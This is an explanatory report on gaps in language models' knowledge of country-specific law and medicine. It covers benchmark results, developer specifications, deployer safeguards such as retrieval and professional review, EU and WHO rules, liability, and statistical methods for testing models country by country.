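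Some differences are large enough to matter to a user. In Maithili, spoken in India, Gemma 3-12B scored 47% and Gemini 37%. Someone who used the overall ranking to choose a model for Maithili speakers would probably have picked Gemini, the weaker of the two in that language.

Results also vary among countries that share a language. Romanou and colleagues compared models' scores on region-specific questions in Spanish and English for 14 Spanish-speaking countries, plus Spain and Puerto Rico. On average, models scored only 0.2 points higher in Spanish. They did better in Spanish for Costa Rica (by 2.3 points) and Cuba (1.4), but better in English for Uruguay (1.6) and Panama (4.4). Panama's figure comes from just 40 questions.

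These numbers measure where asking in Spanish helps, not which country the models know best. One possible cause of the differences is how much of the local record is available in each language. Models scored 3.6 points higher in Chinese than in English on the questions for mainland China, but 1.2 points higher in English on those for Hong Kong, where English is an official language and much of the local record is available in it.

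### Gaps within France

Even in a wealthy country with a widely used language, models can know less about some regions than others. *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 3,132 multiple-choice questions in French about the 13 regions of mainland France and Corsica. The subjects include farming, transport, history and regional expressions. Across 32 open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters, accuracy differed by 12 points between the best-known and least-known regions.

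The strongest of these models was Luciole-23B, made in France. It correctly answered 81.2% of the questions about Île-de-France, the region around Paris, but only 65.0% of those about Centre-Val de Loire, just to the south-west. All the questions were in French, so weak French can't explain the gap.

The mix of subjects may explain part of the difference between regions. Population statistics were among the hardest topics and made up 15% of the questions on Centre-Val de Loire, compared with 5% for Île-de-France. Institutions and government, the easiest topic, made up 4% of the questions on Centre-Val de Loire and 13% for Île-de-France. But the order of the regions was similar for French, European and general multilingual models, as one would expect if they had all learned from text with more about Paris.

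Frontier models may have largely closed this gap. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered about 95% of the questions correctly and GLM-5.3 about 85%. However, an earlier Gemini model wrote the questions from French documents, which could have given Gemini an advantage. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues also report no regional results for the frontier models.

### No local experts sat the exams

INCLUDE-2.0 has no human scores, so it can't show whether a model would lose to a local expert. It's also unclear who the expert would be, because the questions cover 29 subjects and range from school level to professional licensing. A Nigerian doctor might do well on the medical questions and fail an exam on Yorùbá literature, while a model is tested on all the subjects. A fair comparison would match each licensing exam with people who hold that licence, or at least with the official pass mark, as the Taiwanese study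 did.

The exams also test recall more than judgment. Romanou and colleagues warn that a model that scores well on them may still give unsafe advice in response to open-ended questions.

Some questions have more than one reasonable answer, but the test accepts only the exam board's. These include questions about disputed historical events and about religious and political positions. A local historian who disagreed with the board would lose the point, while a model that had learned the official version would get it.

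## Using one model in many jurisdictions

Usually one organisation, the developer, trains a general-purpose model and another, the deployer, builds it into a service, as Penda did with GPT-4o in its clinics. The developer can change what the model knows and how it responds when a question doesn't specify the country. The deployer usually can't retrain the model, but it knows where its users work and can supply instructions, documents and people to check the answers. Which measures help depends on why the model gets a local question wrong.

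### Knowing the rule and applying it

Suppose the owner of the German warehouse asks in English how much notice to give and gets the Californian answer. The owner then asks again, adding "in Germany". If the model now gives the correct four months, it had learned the German rule but defaulted to the wrong jurisdiction. If it gives another wrong figure, it probably hasn't learned the rule.

A model that doesn't know a country's rule lacks competence. If it knows the rule but applies another country's by default, that is better described as a failure of alignment, which here means that the model doesn't use what it knows in the way the user needs. An aligned model would apply the rule for the user's country, ask which country applies when this is unclear, and admit when it doesn't know. A model that confidently states an invented notice period fails in both ways.

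A model may not know which country's rules apply, or it may not know the rules themselves. More training on German law would not have helped the owner who forgot to mention Germany. Asking about the country would not be enough if the model had never seen the collective agreement. Researchers have found both problems. The models that Mor-Lan and colleagues tested often gave American answers by default, and those in the neuroradiology study often got a non-American guideline wrong even when the prompt named it.

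A model's habit of assuming American law is arguably an alignment problem, because developers can train the model to check the jurisdiction before it answers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published what they want their models to do. The habit is statistical rather than deliberate, and the assumption is correct for many people who write in English.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

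The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. A common example is when a user doesn't say which country a question is about.

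The most relevant part of OpenAI's Model Spec is a new section on context. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, the model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action would be costly. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if the bank details have changed. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) describes another option, which is for the model to cover every plausible reading of an ambiguous question if it can.

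Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people ask in English how much notice an employer must give, and 70 of them are in the United States. Always assuming American law, without saying so, would mislead the other 30. Always asking for the country would mislead nobody, but all 100 would have to answer a question first. Answering for the United States and opening with "I'm assuming you're in the US" would take the 70 a few extra seconds to read and would warn the other 30. This is probably the best choice when the user is just curious, but asking is worth the trouble when the user is about to send a dismissal letter.

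KIberblick reports that, under the new section, a model should also weigh the usefulness of clues from earlier conversations against the risk that they are out of date or misleading, and should distinguish what the user said from what the model inferred. A preference inferred from context must never override an explicit instruction. Someone who mentioned a flat in Berlin last year may now be asking on behalf of an employer in Vienna, so the model should check which country the question concerns before applying German law.

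Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that models should be truthful about their uncertainty and follow "relevant social and professional norms". For a stroke patient in Lille, the relevant norms are presumably French, but the model can follow them only if it knows where the patient is.

The Model Spec's provisions on local law mostly concern what the model itself may do. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version in 2024, told models to comply with applicable laws and noted that legality may depend on where the developer and the user are. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) allowed local adaptation to override only the weakest defaults, unless legal compliance required more. It also promised to be open when it significantly changes a model's behaviour because of local laws. Mowshowitz reports that these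 high-level principles are unchanged in the new version, which puts more emphasis on not violating applicable laws. A model could comply with all of these provisions and still wrongly advise a German employer to follow Californian practice when dismissing someone, because giving that advice would not break any law.

Anthropic guides its Claude models with a constitution published in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's principles and rules of action. On local questions, the two lead to much the same behaviour. Under the constitution, Claude should look for a user's unstated standards, seek clarification when a request is truly ambiguous, and acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge. Its confidence should also follow the evidence, even when an official body disagrees. This is sensible for questions of fact but of limited use for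 questions of law. A French doctor, for example, needs to know that the law requires a further test to confirm brain death, whether or not the test adds anything medically.

Both documents describe intentions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Changed bank details are an obvious reason to stop, but a fluent question in English about notice periods contains no such warning. A model is most likely to use its default on this kind of question.

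### Naming the country

A deployer can deal with much of this by telling the model where the user is. It can add a sentence such as "The user is a nurse in a public clinic in Kenya" to the standing instructions that the model receives with every question, or it can let users choose their country from a menu. Either method takes little effort and removes the need to guess.

Giving a model the location helps, but not enough to prevent errors. The Gemini models that Bergamaschi and colleagues tested still did worse on international cases when given the region. In the study by Curran and colleagues, most of the answers about Sydney contained an error even though the prompt named the city.

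Naming the country can also make errors harder to notice, because local details such as a British emergency number could reassure a reader who would have questioned an obviously American answer.

Specifying the country may also not be enough. Montana's dismissal law differs from that of other US states, and normal blood oxygen levels differ between Nairobi and Mombasa. A deployer can add such details to the instructions, as Penda did with its cough syrup and its fluids for dehydration, but only after someone notices each problem. Fixed instructions also fail for users who work across borders. A German company's helpdesk that tells the model "our users are in Germany" will mislead a manager who has just hired someone in Austria.

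One easy addition to the prompt is an instruction to begin every answer with the jurisdiction and the rule it relies on. This doesn't make the answer correct, but a reader asking about another state who sees "Under California law" will know that the model applied the wrong state's law.

### Supplying the current text

Retrieval supplies knowledge the model lacks. The deployer keeps a collection of current statutes or guidelines for each country, and a search program adds the relevant passages to each prompt.

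Giving the model the relevant document has the best evidence of these measures, because most of the errors in the neuroradiology study disappeared once the models had the full guideline. But the researchers had already chosen the right document, and a working service would have to find it. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that giving a model the wrong document can be worse than giving it none.

The warehouse owner could easily run into this problem if a service that searches for English sources finds WIPO's outdated translation of the German Civil Code. The model would read it correctly and cite an apparently authoritative source, but still state the notice period as two months instead of four. A deployer can reduce the risk by storing a date and a country with every document, excluding versions that are no longer in force, and showing users both.

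Most of the work is in keeping the document collection current. A service that covers employment law, tax and medicine in 30 countries needs 90 collections, and people who can read each language to notice when rules change. One hospital in one country has much less to maintain. Retrieval also can't supply information that nobody has written down, such as the payment that usually ends a German dismissal case.

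Some practitioners doubt that documents help as much as the neuroradiology results suggest. In The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world*, Ido Wolf, head of oncology at Ichilov Medical Center in Tel Aviv, writes that limiting models to selected literature and guidelines did not necessarily improve their answers about cancer treatment, and sometimes made them worse. Wolf gives no figures, but the two findings are compatible. The neuroradiology questions asked which scan a given guideline recommends, so the answer was in the text, whereas a decision about a particular cancer patient may depend on a lot of information that the guideline leaves out. This is a reason to add local documents without restricting the model to them, although an unrestricted model may also fall back on American practice.

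### Specialist products

A deployer can instead buy a product made for doctors or lawyers. These products usually combine a language model with a collection of professional sources, so a buyer might naturally expect them to beat a general chatbot.

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, they did not. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, compared three general-purpose models with two clinical tools: OpenEvidence, which also appeared in Hart's telemedicine study, and UpToDate Expert AI. According to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, the general models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The first two parts of the comparison used 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 500 tasks from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical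 AI tools in physician tests* and The Jerusalem Post report these scores:

| System | Type | Exam questions (%) | HealthBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General | above 89.6 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | Clinical | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | Clinical | 88.4 | 61.3 |

OpenEvidence made four times as many errors as Gemini on the exam questions. But the exam questions and HealthBench are both public, and the peer reviewers objected that the general models may have seen the answers in training. OpenAI also created HealthBench, and its own model came first on it.

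The researchers responded with a third part, using 100 questions that clinicians had asked in their work. Twelve physicians graded the answers, with three assessing each one without knowing which system had written it. They also preferred the general models on correctness, completeness and clarity. Two outside experts told Spichak that this was the most convincing part of the study. One of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, added that the general models' more fluent and conversational style would have helped them. The same preference may have led graders to rate the Kenyan doctors' short answers lower.

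Both companies rejected the result. UpToDate objected that the sample was small, that nobody could reproduce the result and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard for a correct answer. OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper and accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, because they had earlier asked the company for access to its system for an in-house medical AI. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the rules required. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence did better than the general models, but OpenEvidence had helped develop and carry out the data collection and had paid the physicians who graded the answers. Neither comparison settles the matter, though the one in *Nature Medicine* was at least not run by a company whose product it tested.

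Further training in a field does not reliably help either. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B, a small general model, with UltraMedical, a version trained further on medical text. The models had to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options, and then judge whether a term in a patient's notes was jargon.

The general model scored 76.1% on definitions and UltraMedical scored 74.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. On recognising jargon, where guessing would score 50%, the general model scored 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1%. UltraMedical labelled too many ordinary words as specialist terms. It also tended to be wrong more often than its confidence implied, a serious fault in a model that should flag uncertainty. These models are far smaller than any frontier model, so the result is a reason for caution about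 medical training but doesn't establish how well current products perform.

None of these tests measured whether the systems knew the rules of a particular country. The exam questions are American in style, and the clinicians' questions probably came from American practice too. A tool can specialise in medicine without covering Kenyan guidelines, so a hospital in Nairobi would learn more by asking the vendor which of those guidelines the product contains, and when they were last updated, than from any of these scores.

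Specialist products may still be worth having for other reasons. Joel Selanikio, a pediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital, told Spichak that OpenEvidence gives better answers than frontier models, partly because it supplies references and has a layout designed for clinicians. He also said that following all its recommendations for every patient would be "a huge waste of resources". Adam Rodman, another physician, uses OpenEvidence to look up drug doses but takes difficult cases to a general model. References also let doctors see which country's guideline an answer comes from, which is useful to those outside the United States.

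### National and regional models

Several governments would prefer a model built by people in their own region. The largest European project of this kind is EUROPA, which is to build an open-source model that works in all 24 official EU languages. The group of organisations behind it, led by the Italian company Domyn, won the EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). The challenge called for more than 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. That is about 17 times as many as in Luciole-23B, the French model that did best among the smaller models on questions about French regions.

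The plan concerns languages, but one language can span several jurisdictions. German is an official language in Germany, Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg, four of the EU's 27 member states, so a question in German about notice periods has several possible answers. EUROPA would itself be one model serving many jurisdictions, so its developers will also have to deal with default assumptions about jurisdiction.

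We can't yet tell from EUROPA whether a regional model of this size answers questions about its region better, and the evidence from existing models is mixed. Chinese-made models did best on LexRubric's questions about Chinese law, and a small model trained on Taiwanese text cited Taiwan's statutes correctly more often than any frontier model, though it still rarely did so. But France's Mistral Large usually gave the American answer to neuroradiology questions, even in French.

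A larger foreign model can know more about a place than a smaller model trained locally. In the test of French regional knowledge, GLM-5.3, a much stronger model from China, did better across all the regions than Luciole did on the region around Paris. Local training may still help a model beat others of its size.

### One strong model or local ones?

The best case for using one strong model with local documents starts with the fact that laws change. When a parliament amends a statute, the deployer can replace one document the same day, and the next answer can use the new rule. Correcting what a model learned in training takes longer and may not fully remove the old version. The same model can also serve 30 countries, so each benefits from investment that no small country could afford alone. Finally, users and inspectors can read the documents to check a detail such as a notice period, which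 they can't do by looking inside the model.

The best argument for local models begins with knowledge that isn't on the public internet. For example, the meaning of "FGC" at Penda is in confidential patient notes. A national health service could train a model on such notes under its own privacy law, but might refuse to send them to a foreign company. A local developer also has a reason to care about Kinyarwanda or a Ghanaian school syllabus, which are a very small part of a global company's market. Designing a system around Kinyarwanda could also reduce the extra cost of answering in that language.

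A country may also want its own model for reasons of control, which have little to do with accuracy. A foreign company can raise its prices, withdraw from the country or replace a model that a hospital has spent months checking. The European Commission wants Europe to build advanced AI on its own infrastructure, and Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president responsible for technology, told the Commission's press service that Europe could lead "on its own terms". A government could reasonably accept a somewhat weaker model if no foreign company could withdraw it.

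A country can keep control of the model it uses without training one from scratch. A hospital can download a strong open-weight model from anywhere, run it on its own computers and keep the same version for as long as it likes. It can then add local documents or train the model further on local notes, though UltraMedical shows why it should test whether the extra training helped. For questions answered in statutes and guidelines, a strong model with the right documents currently looks like the better choice. Local training has more to offer where the knowledge exists only in private records, but no published comparison has tested the two approaches on such records.

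### Sign-off by a local professional

Under the last option, the model drafts an answer, and a local professional approves or corrects it before anyone acts on it. A German employment lawyer would quickly reject the Californian notice. The lawyer could also add unwritten knowledge, such as the settlement the local labour court is likely to suggest.

Anthropic and OpenAI both require a professional's involvement in some uses of their models. The version of Anthropic's usage policy in force from September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review legal, medical and certain other advice that a business gives to consumers with Claude's help. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. Anthropic requires a professional qualified in the field,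 which isn't quite enough for a local question, because a Californian lawyer is qualified in law and might approve the Californian answer to a question from another jurisdiction.

Review is expensive, as the estimate for Rwanda showed, and it takes up the time of the people whose scarcity made the model attractive. It can also fail unnoticed, as it did at Penda, where more than half of the model's harmful recommendations reached the clinicians' final notes at least in part.

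A deployer can reduce the reviewer's work by sending only the answers that the model marks as uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the model marks 200 as uncertain. If 60 of the errors are among those 200 and the reviewer catches 50 of them, 30 errors reach users. If the model's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, only about 16 errors will be among the 200. A reviewer who catches the same share will find about 13, and about 67 will reach users. The reviewer does the same amount of work in both cases, so a model that reliably marks the answers it is likely to get wrong can be more useful to a deployer than one that is slightly more accurate.

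Local errors are harder to catch by reviewing only low-confidence answers, because a model that has assumed the wrong country may still be highly confident. A deployer could send answers on some subjects for review regardless of confidence, such as dismissals, prescriptions for children, and any subject on which national rules are known to conflict.

### What the EU and the WHO ask for

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems. Under paragraph 4, the data must take into account the characteristics particular to the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system is meant to be used, to the extent that its purpose requires. Under Article 42, a system is presumed to meet this requirement if its developer trained and tested it on data that reflect that setting.

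The rule does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it with a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, dismissal and the work of courts. For AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, it will apply from 2 August 2028.

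Even then, its reach will be limited. Software sold to help employers decide whom to dismiss would be high-risk, but a general chatbot that happens to answer the warehouse owner's question probably would not. The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, include no equivalent of Article 10(4). A company that builds a high-risk product on somebody else's model can't change the original training data, but it can choose the test data. For a product sold in Germany and Portugal, Article 10(4) is most naturally read as requiring tests that reflect both countries, though it sets no minimum score for either.

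The World Health Organization's advice is not binding, but it is more specific about evaluation. *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2023) recommends validating a system on independent data representative of the population and setting where it will be used. Good results from an American hospital would therefore not be enough to validate a system for a clinic in Rwanda. WHO's 2024 guidance on large general-purpose models in health adds that, after release, independent auditors should examine models used on a large scale and publish the results broken down by user group, for instance by age, race or disability.

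This advice is hard to follow for the countries that need it most. A local evaluation takes local clinicians' time, and developers now replace their models every few months. By the time a health ministry finishes testing one version, its supplier may offer another, so the contract should at least require the supplier to give notice when the model changes.

### Who answers for a local error

The person who acts on the advice usually bears the consequences first. If the warehouse owner dismisses an employee without consulting the works council, the dismissal is void no matter who suggested it, and the employee can bring a claim against the owner without having to pursue a software company. A doctor is likewise responsible for prescribing an unsuitable drug, even if a model proposed it.

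A deployer can be liable to its customers for a chatbot's wrong answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had told a passenger to apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's rules didn't allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. The decision isn't binding in other cases, but a company that offers legal or medical answers in ten countries should probably expect courts to reason similarly if it gets a local rule wrong.

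Developers try to pass responsibility on by contract. Anthropic's usage policy makes the organisation that uses Claude for high-risk advice responsible for its accuracy and appropriateness. Such a contract doesn't necessarily bind an injured patient, who never signed it. A new EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product for which the manufacturer can be liable without fault. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim compensation under it for injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for purely financial loss, so it would not help the warehouse owner. It might help a patient, but under the directive information is not a product, so courts will have to decide whether a model's wrong advice counts as a defect in software or only as information.

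The law is therefore uncertain and varies by country, but it is easier to see who could have prevented each error. Only the developer can change a model's tendency to apply American rules when nobody has named a country. The deployer chose to offer the service in Germany, so it should supply the German legal texts and check that they are current. A local lawyer who approves an answer vouches for the judgment in it, and the owner has to give the facts truthfully. A contract could allocate the costs in the same way, with the developer paying for a bad default and the deployer for an outdated statute. To apply the contract, the parties would need a record of the question, the instructions, the documents retrieved and the model version, because different errors can produce the same wrong notice period.

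## How to test for local gaps that an average hides

A deployer that may have to pay for a local error needs to find it before a user does, and an overall score is a poor place to look. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly for most countries but only 60% for one country, which supplies 2% of the test. Its overall score is:

0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 60% = 94.3%

If the model did equally well everywhere, it would score 95%. The 0.7-point difference is too small to detect reliably in a test of 1,000 questions, where chance alone can shift the score by about 1.4 points either way. But users in the weak country get a wrong answer eight times as often as users elsewhere.

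So a test should report a score for each country and, within each country, for each kind of question. On a German employment test, 80% of the questions might have the same answer in any country, such as counting four months forward from a date, while the other 20% are about German law. A model that gets 95% of the first kind right but only 60% of the second would still score 88% overall.

### How many questions each country needs

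Splitting the score leaves few questions in each group. In the example, only 20 of the 1,000 questions come from the weak country. A model that is right 60% of the time would get about 12 of them right, but could easily get 8 or 16 by luck.

Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference between 80% accuracy in one country and 60% in another. They would usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference, and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The number of questions needed in each country is then:

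n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 82

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, the 0.84 to the 80% chance, and 0.7 is the average of the two accuracies. Smaller differences require far more questions, about 290 per country for accuracies of 80% and 70%, and about 1,090 for 80% and 75%.

Even a huge test can have too few questions from one country to reveal a local gap. INCLUDE-2.0, by Romanou and colleagues, has only 42 questions from Cyprus, 18 from Kuwait and 9 from Tanzania.

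*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which gives advice on testing AI systems that write code, recommends calculating the sample size before running a test. In one example it cites, collecting more responses to each question cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. Repeating questions averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but it can't make up for a narrow set of questions.

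Testing many countries at once creates false alarms. If a model is equally good in 30 countries and each has a 5% risk of a false alarm, there is a 79% chance that at least one will look weak. A stricter threshold solves this, but roughly doubles the number of questions needed from 82. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after a correction of this kind.

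Ten rewordings of one question also don't count as ten questions, because a model that doesn't know the rule will probably get all of them wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats each question and its rewordings as one unit. It also cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40–60% too small. If so, a reported margin of 3 points should be 5 to 7.5 points.

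Dangerous errors need a separate count, and 82 questions are too few to rule them out. A model that makes none in 82 answers could still have a dangerous error rate as high as 3.6%.

### Change only the country

If a test uses the same case in each country and changes only the place, differences in case difficulty don't affect the comparison. Curran and colleagues took this approach from comparative law, where scholars often start with a practical problem and compare how each legal system solves it, because statutes with similar names may serve different purposes.

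The set should include both places where the rule stays the same and places where it changes. In the warehouse case, the employer might ask whether the law requires a reason for the dismissal.

| Original place | New place | Does the rule change? | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Texas | No | The answer stays the same |
| California | Montana | Yes | The answer changes |
| California | Germany | Yes | The answer changes |

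A model that always gives the Californian answer passes only the Texas test, where that answer is also correct. A model that changes its answer whenever the place name changes passes the other two tests but fails the Texas one. Graders must also check that a changed answer is correct, since a model could replace California's rule with Austria's when the question is about Germany.

Using the same cases also reduces the number needed. Suppose 100 cases produce these results:

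| | Right for Germany | Wrong for Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Right for California | 55 | 25 |
| Wrong for California | 5 | 15 |

Across 100 cases, each tested for both places, the model is right 80% of the time for California and 60% for Germany. It is right only for California in 25 cases and only for Germany in 5. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, ignores the 70 cases with the same result in both places and calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would be by chance. With this pattern, about 57 paired cases would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with 82 separate questions for each place.

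*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this type for Chinese, Californian and German law. Its 6,149 questions come from 385 sets of facts about 55 legal issues, so they provide far less independent evidence than 6,149 unrelated questions would. In one case, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. The contract may depend on a guardian's ratification in China and on a legal representative's consent or later approval in Germany. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it.

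In one task, the model gets the name of a single place and must give the right conclusion. In another, it gets a pool of conclusions and must match one to each of the three places.

| Model | One place (% correct) | All three matched (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 40.5 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 43.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 86.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 27.6 |

GPT-5.6's results don't fit well with Yang and colleagues' claim that models can recognise the right legal conclusions but fail to attach them to the right countries, though that may be true of some models. A model that swaps two countries still gets the third one right, but GPT-5.6 matched each place correctly only 47–51% of the time, hardly more often than it matched all three, so when it failed it usually got all three wrong. Llama 3.3 70B, a much weaker model from 2024, matched California correctly 78%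 of the time and Germany 66%.

GPT-5.6 may have scored low because it often gave its answers in a form that the scoring program did not accept. Reading a few dozen of the answers marked wrong would settle this, and is worth doing whenever a strong model scores surprisingly low.

### Ask in both languages, with and without the country

Asking about both countries' laws in both languages gives four versions of each case. As with INCLUDE-2.0's paired translations, failure in both languages suggests that the model lacks the knowledge. If the model does badly in German on both countries' laws, the problem is more likely the language. If it fails only on German law in English, it may be applying American rules because the question is in English. A lawyer should check the translations.

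Some versions should name no country at all. These have no single correct answer, so graders score how the model handles the missing information:

- it asks which country the question concerns;
- it answers for one country and states that assumption;
- it compares several countries or explains that the rules vary;
- it applies one country's rules without a warning.

*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* used a similar scheme, but it gave American answers the same label whether or not they stated their assumptions. An employer can correct a stated assumption, so a deployer should count the two kinds of answer separately.

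The test should also use the instructions the model will have in the actual service. With no added instructions, the American-made models in the study applied US rules in 29% of their answers to English prompts. When they were told to give only one answer, the share rose to 70%. A deployer that asks for short, direct answers could cause the same change without intending to.

Models assume an American setting less often when they answer real questions than when they answer questions written to expose the problem. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected 3,077 English-language requests for information from people's conversations with chatbots and put them to three models. About 9% of the answers assumed an American setting when nothing in the question suggested one, and web search did not reduce the overall rate.

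This 9% is also an average that could hide a gap. The collection includes requests such as "Foods high in protein", which have much the same answer everywhere. A legal service needs the rate for questions about tax or employment rights, which could be much higher.

A single written question also can't show whether a model would find out missing facts in conversation. *DLawBench* (2026) tests legal consultations over several turns, with separate results for Chinese and American law. On Chinese law, the nine highest-ranked models scored 0.80 to 0.90 out of 1 for covering the facts, but only 0.39 to 0.64 for inquiry.

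### Choose the questions before seeing the answers

EuroExec requires experts to rewrite questions that a model answered easily. A rule like this makes a test harder, but it can also hide a local gap. Suppose a model fails 50 of 500 questions about California and 200 of 500 about Germany. If the researchers keep only the failed questions, a second model might get 20% right in each group. The two groups would then look equally difficult, even though 450 questions about California were removed and only 300 about Germany.

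Keeping only questions that models answer well causes the opposite problem. CrossLex kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed on the answer and cited suitable law, and legal reviewers then checked the questions that passed. The filter removes many faulty questions, but also difficult ones that one of the three models got wrong. The near-perfect scores for single places are therefore weak evidence of how well models know German law in general.

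A deployer can avoid both problems by drawing questions at random from those its users in each country ask. Experts can remove duplicates and nonsensical questions, but they should do so before seeing any model's answers. They can also add questions about known trouble spots, such as rules that conflict between countries, and report those results separately.

The test also needs control questions whose answers don't depend on the place. Suppose a model scores 85% on medical questions from British clinics and 65% on those from Kenyan clinics. On the clinics' control questions, such as how a drug works, it scores 90% and 82%. About 8 of the 20 points may come from differences in wording, language or difficulty, which leaves 12 that could reflect local medicine. The same people should write the controls and the other questions in the same style, or the controls will introduce a difference of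 their own.

### Compare confidence with accuracy

Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers about California and 100 about Germany, and gets 91 right for California and 62 for Germany. Its confidence is about right for California but much too high for Germany. Researchers would miss this difference if they compared confidence with accuracy only across all places combined.

Consistency is another measure of confidence. Curran and colleagues asked each question ten times and counted how often the most common answer appeared word for word. Error rates tended to be lower when that answer appeared more often, with a rank correlation of −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Because this correlation compares error rates across levels of agreement, it overstates how well agreement predicts whether an individual answer is right.

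Asking a model the same question several times takes little enough effort to be worthwhile for an important legal question, but it reveals missing facts better than wrong defaults. This is because a model may give several different figures when it guesses at a notice period, but may repeat the same wrong answer ten times when it assumes American law applies.

### Give experts and the model the same task

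To find out whether the model loses to local experts, the researchers need experts who, like the model, are seeing the questions for the first time. The experts and the model should have the same facts, the same access to statutes or guidelines, a similar length limit and the same instructions about the intended reader. The experts need enough time to finish the job properly, even though the model may answer in seconds. The researchers should record how long the experts take, along with their training and years of practice.

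If the service will use retrieval, the relevant test gives both the model and the local experts the documents. Repeating the test from memory shows how much the documents help each side.

Different people should write the checklist, answer the question and grade the answers. Six German employment lawyers can do this by swapping roles after each case. For one case, the first lawyer writes the question and checklist, the second answers it, and the third and fourth grade the answers blind. On a sample of cases, the fifth can write another checklist without seeing the original. If the two checklists have little in common, a low score may only mean that the model emphasised different points.

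The person the user would otherwise ask should also take the test. In the warehouse case, that means testing some bookkeepers and counting "ask a lawyer" separately from a wrong answer.

### Can a language model do the grading?

Expert grading is slow, so researchers often use an LLM judge instead. Arnal and colleagues tested this substitution on EuroExec by having DeepSeek V4 Pro grade the same answers that the professionals graded.

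| Model graded | Rubric, people | Rubric, judge | Checklist, people (%) | Checklist, judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4 | 51.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5 | 39.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9 | 34.5 |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8 | 27.2 |

The judge ranked the models in the same order as the human graders did. On the rubric, it scored the best models higher than the human graders did and the weakest models lower. On the checklist, it gave every model a lower score than the human graders did, with the largest gaps for the weak models. The judge could help a buyer choose between models, but a pass mark set for human graders would not work for its scores.

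The judge's rankings agreed with an individual expert's more closely (0.47 on Kendall's coefficient) than two experts' rankings agreed with each other (0.34). Arnal and colleagues attribute this to the judge's more extreme scores, but Kendall's coefficient uses only the order of the answers, so stretching the scale would not raise it. A more likely reason is that the judge's grades vary less at random than one person's, though a consistent judge can still make the same mistake every time.

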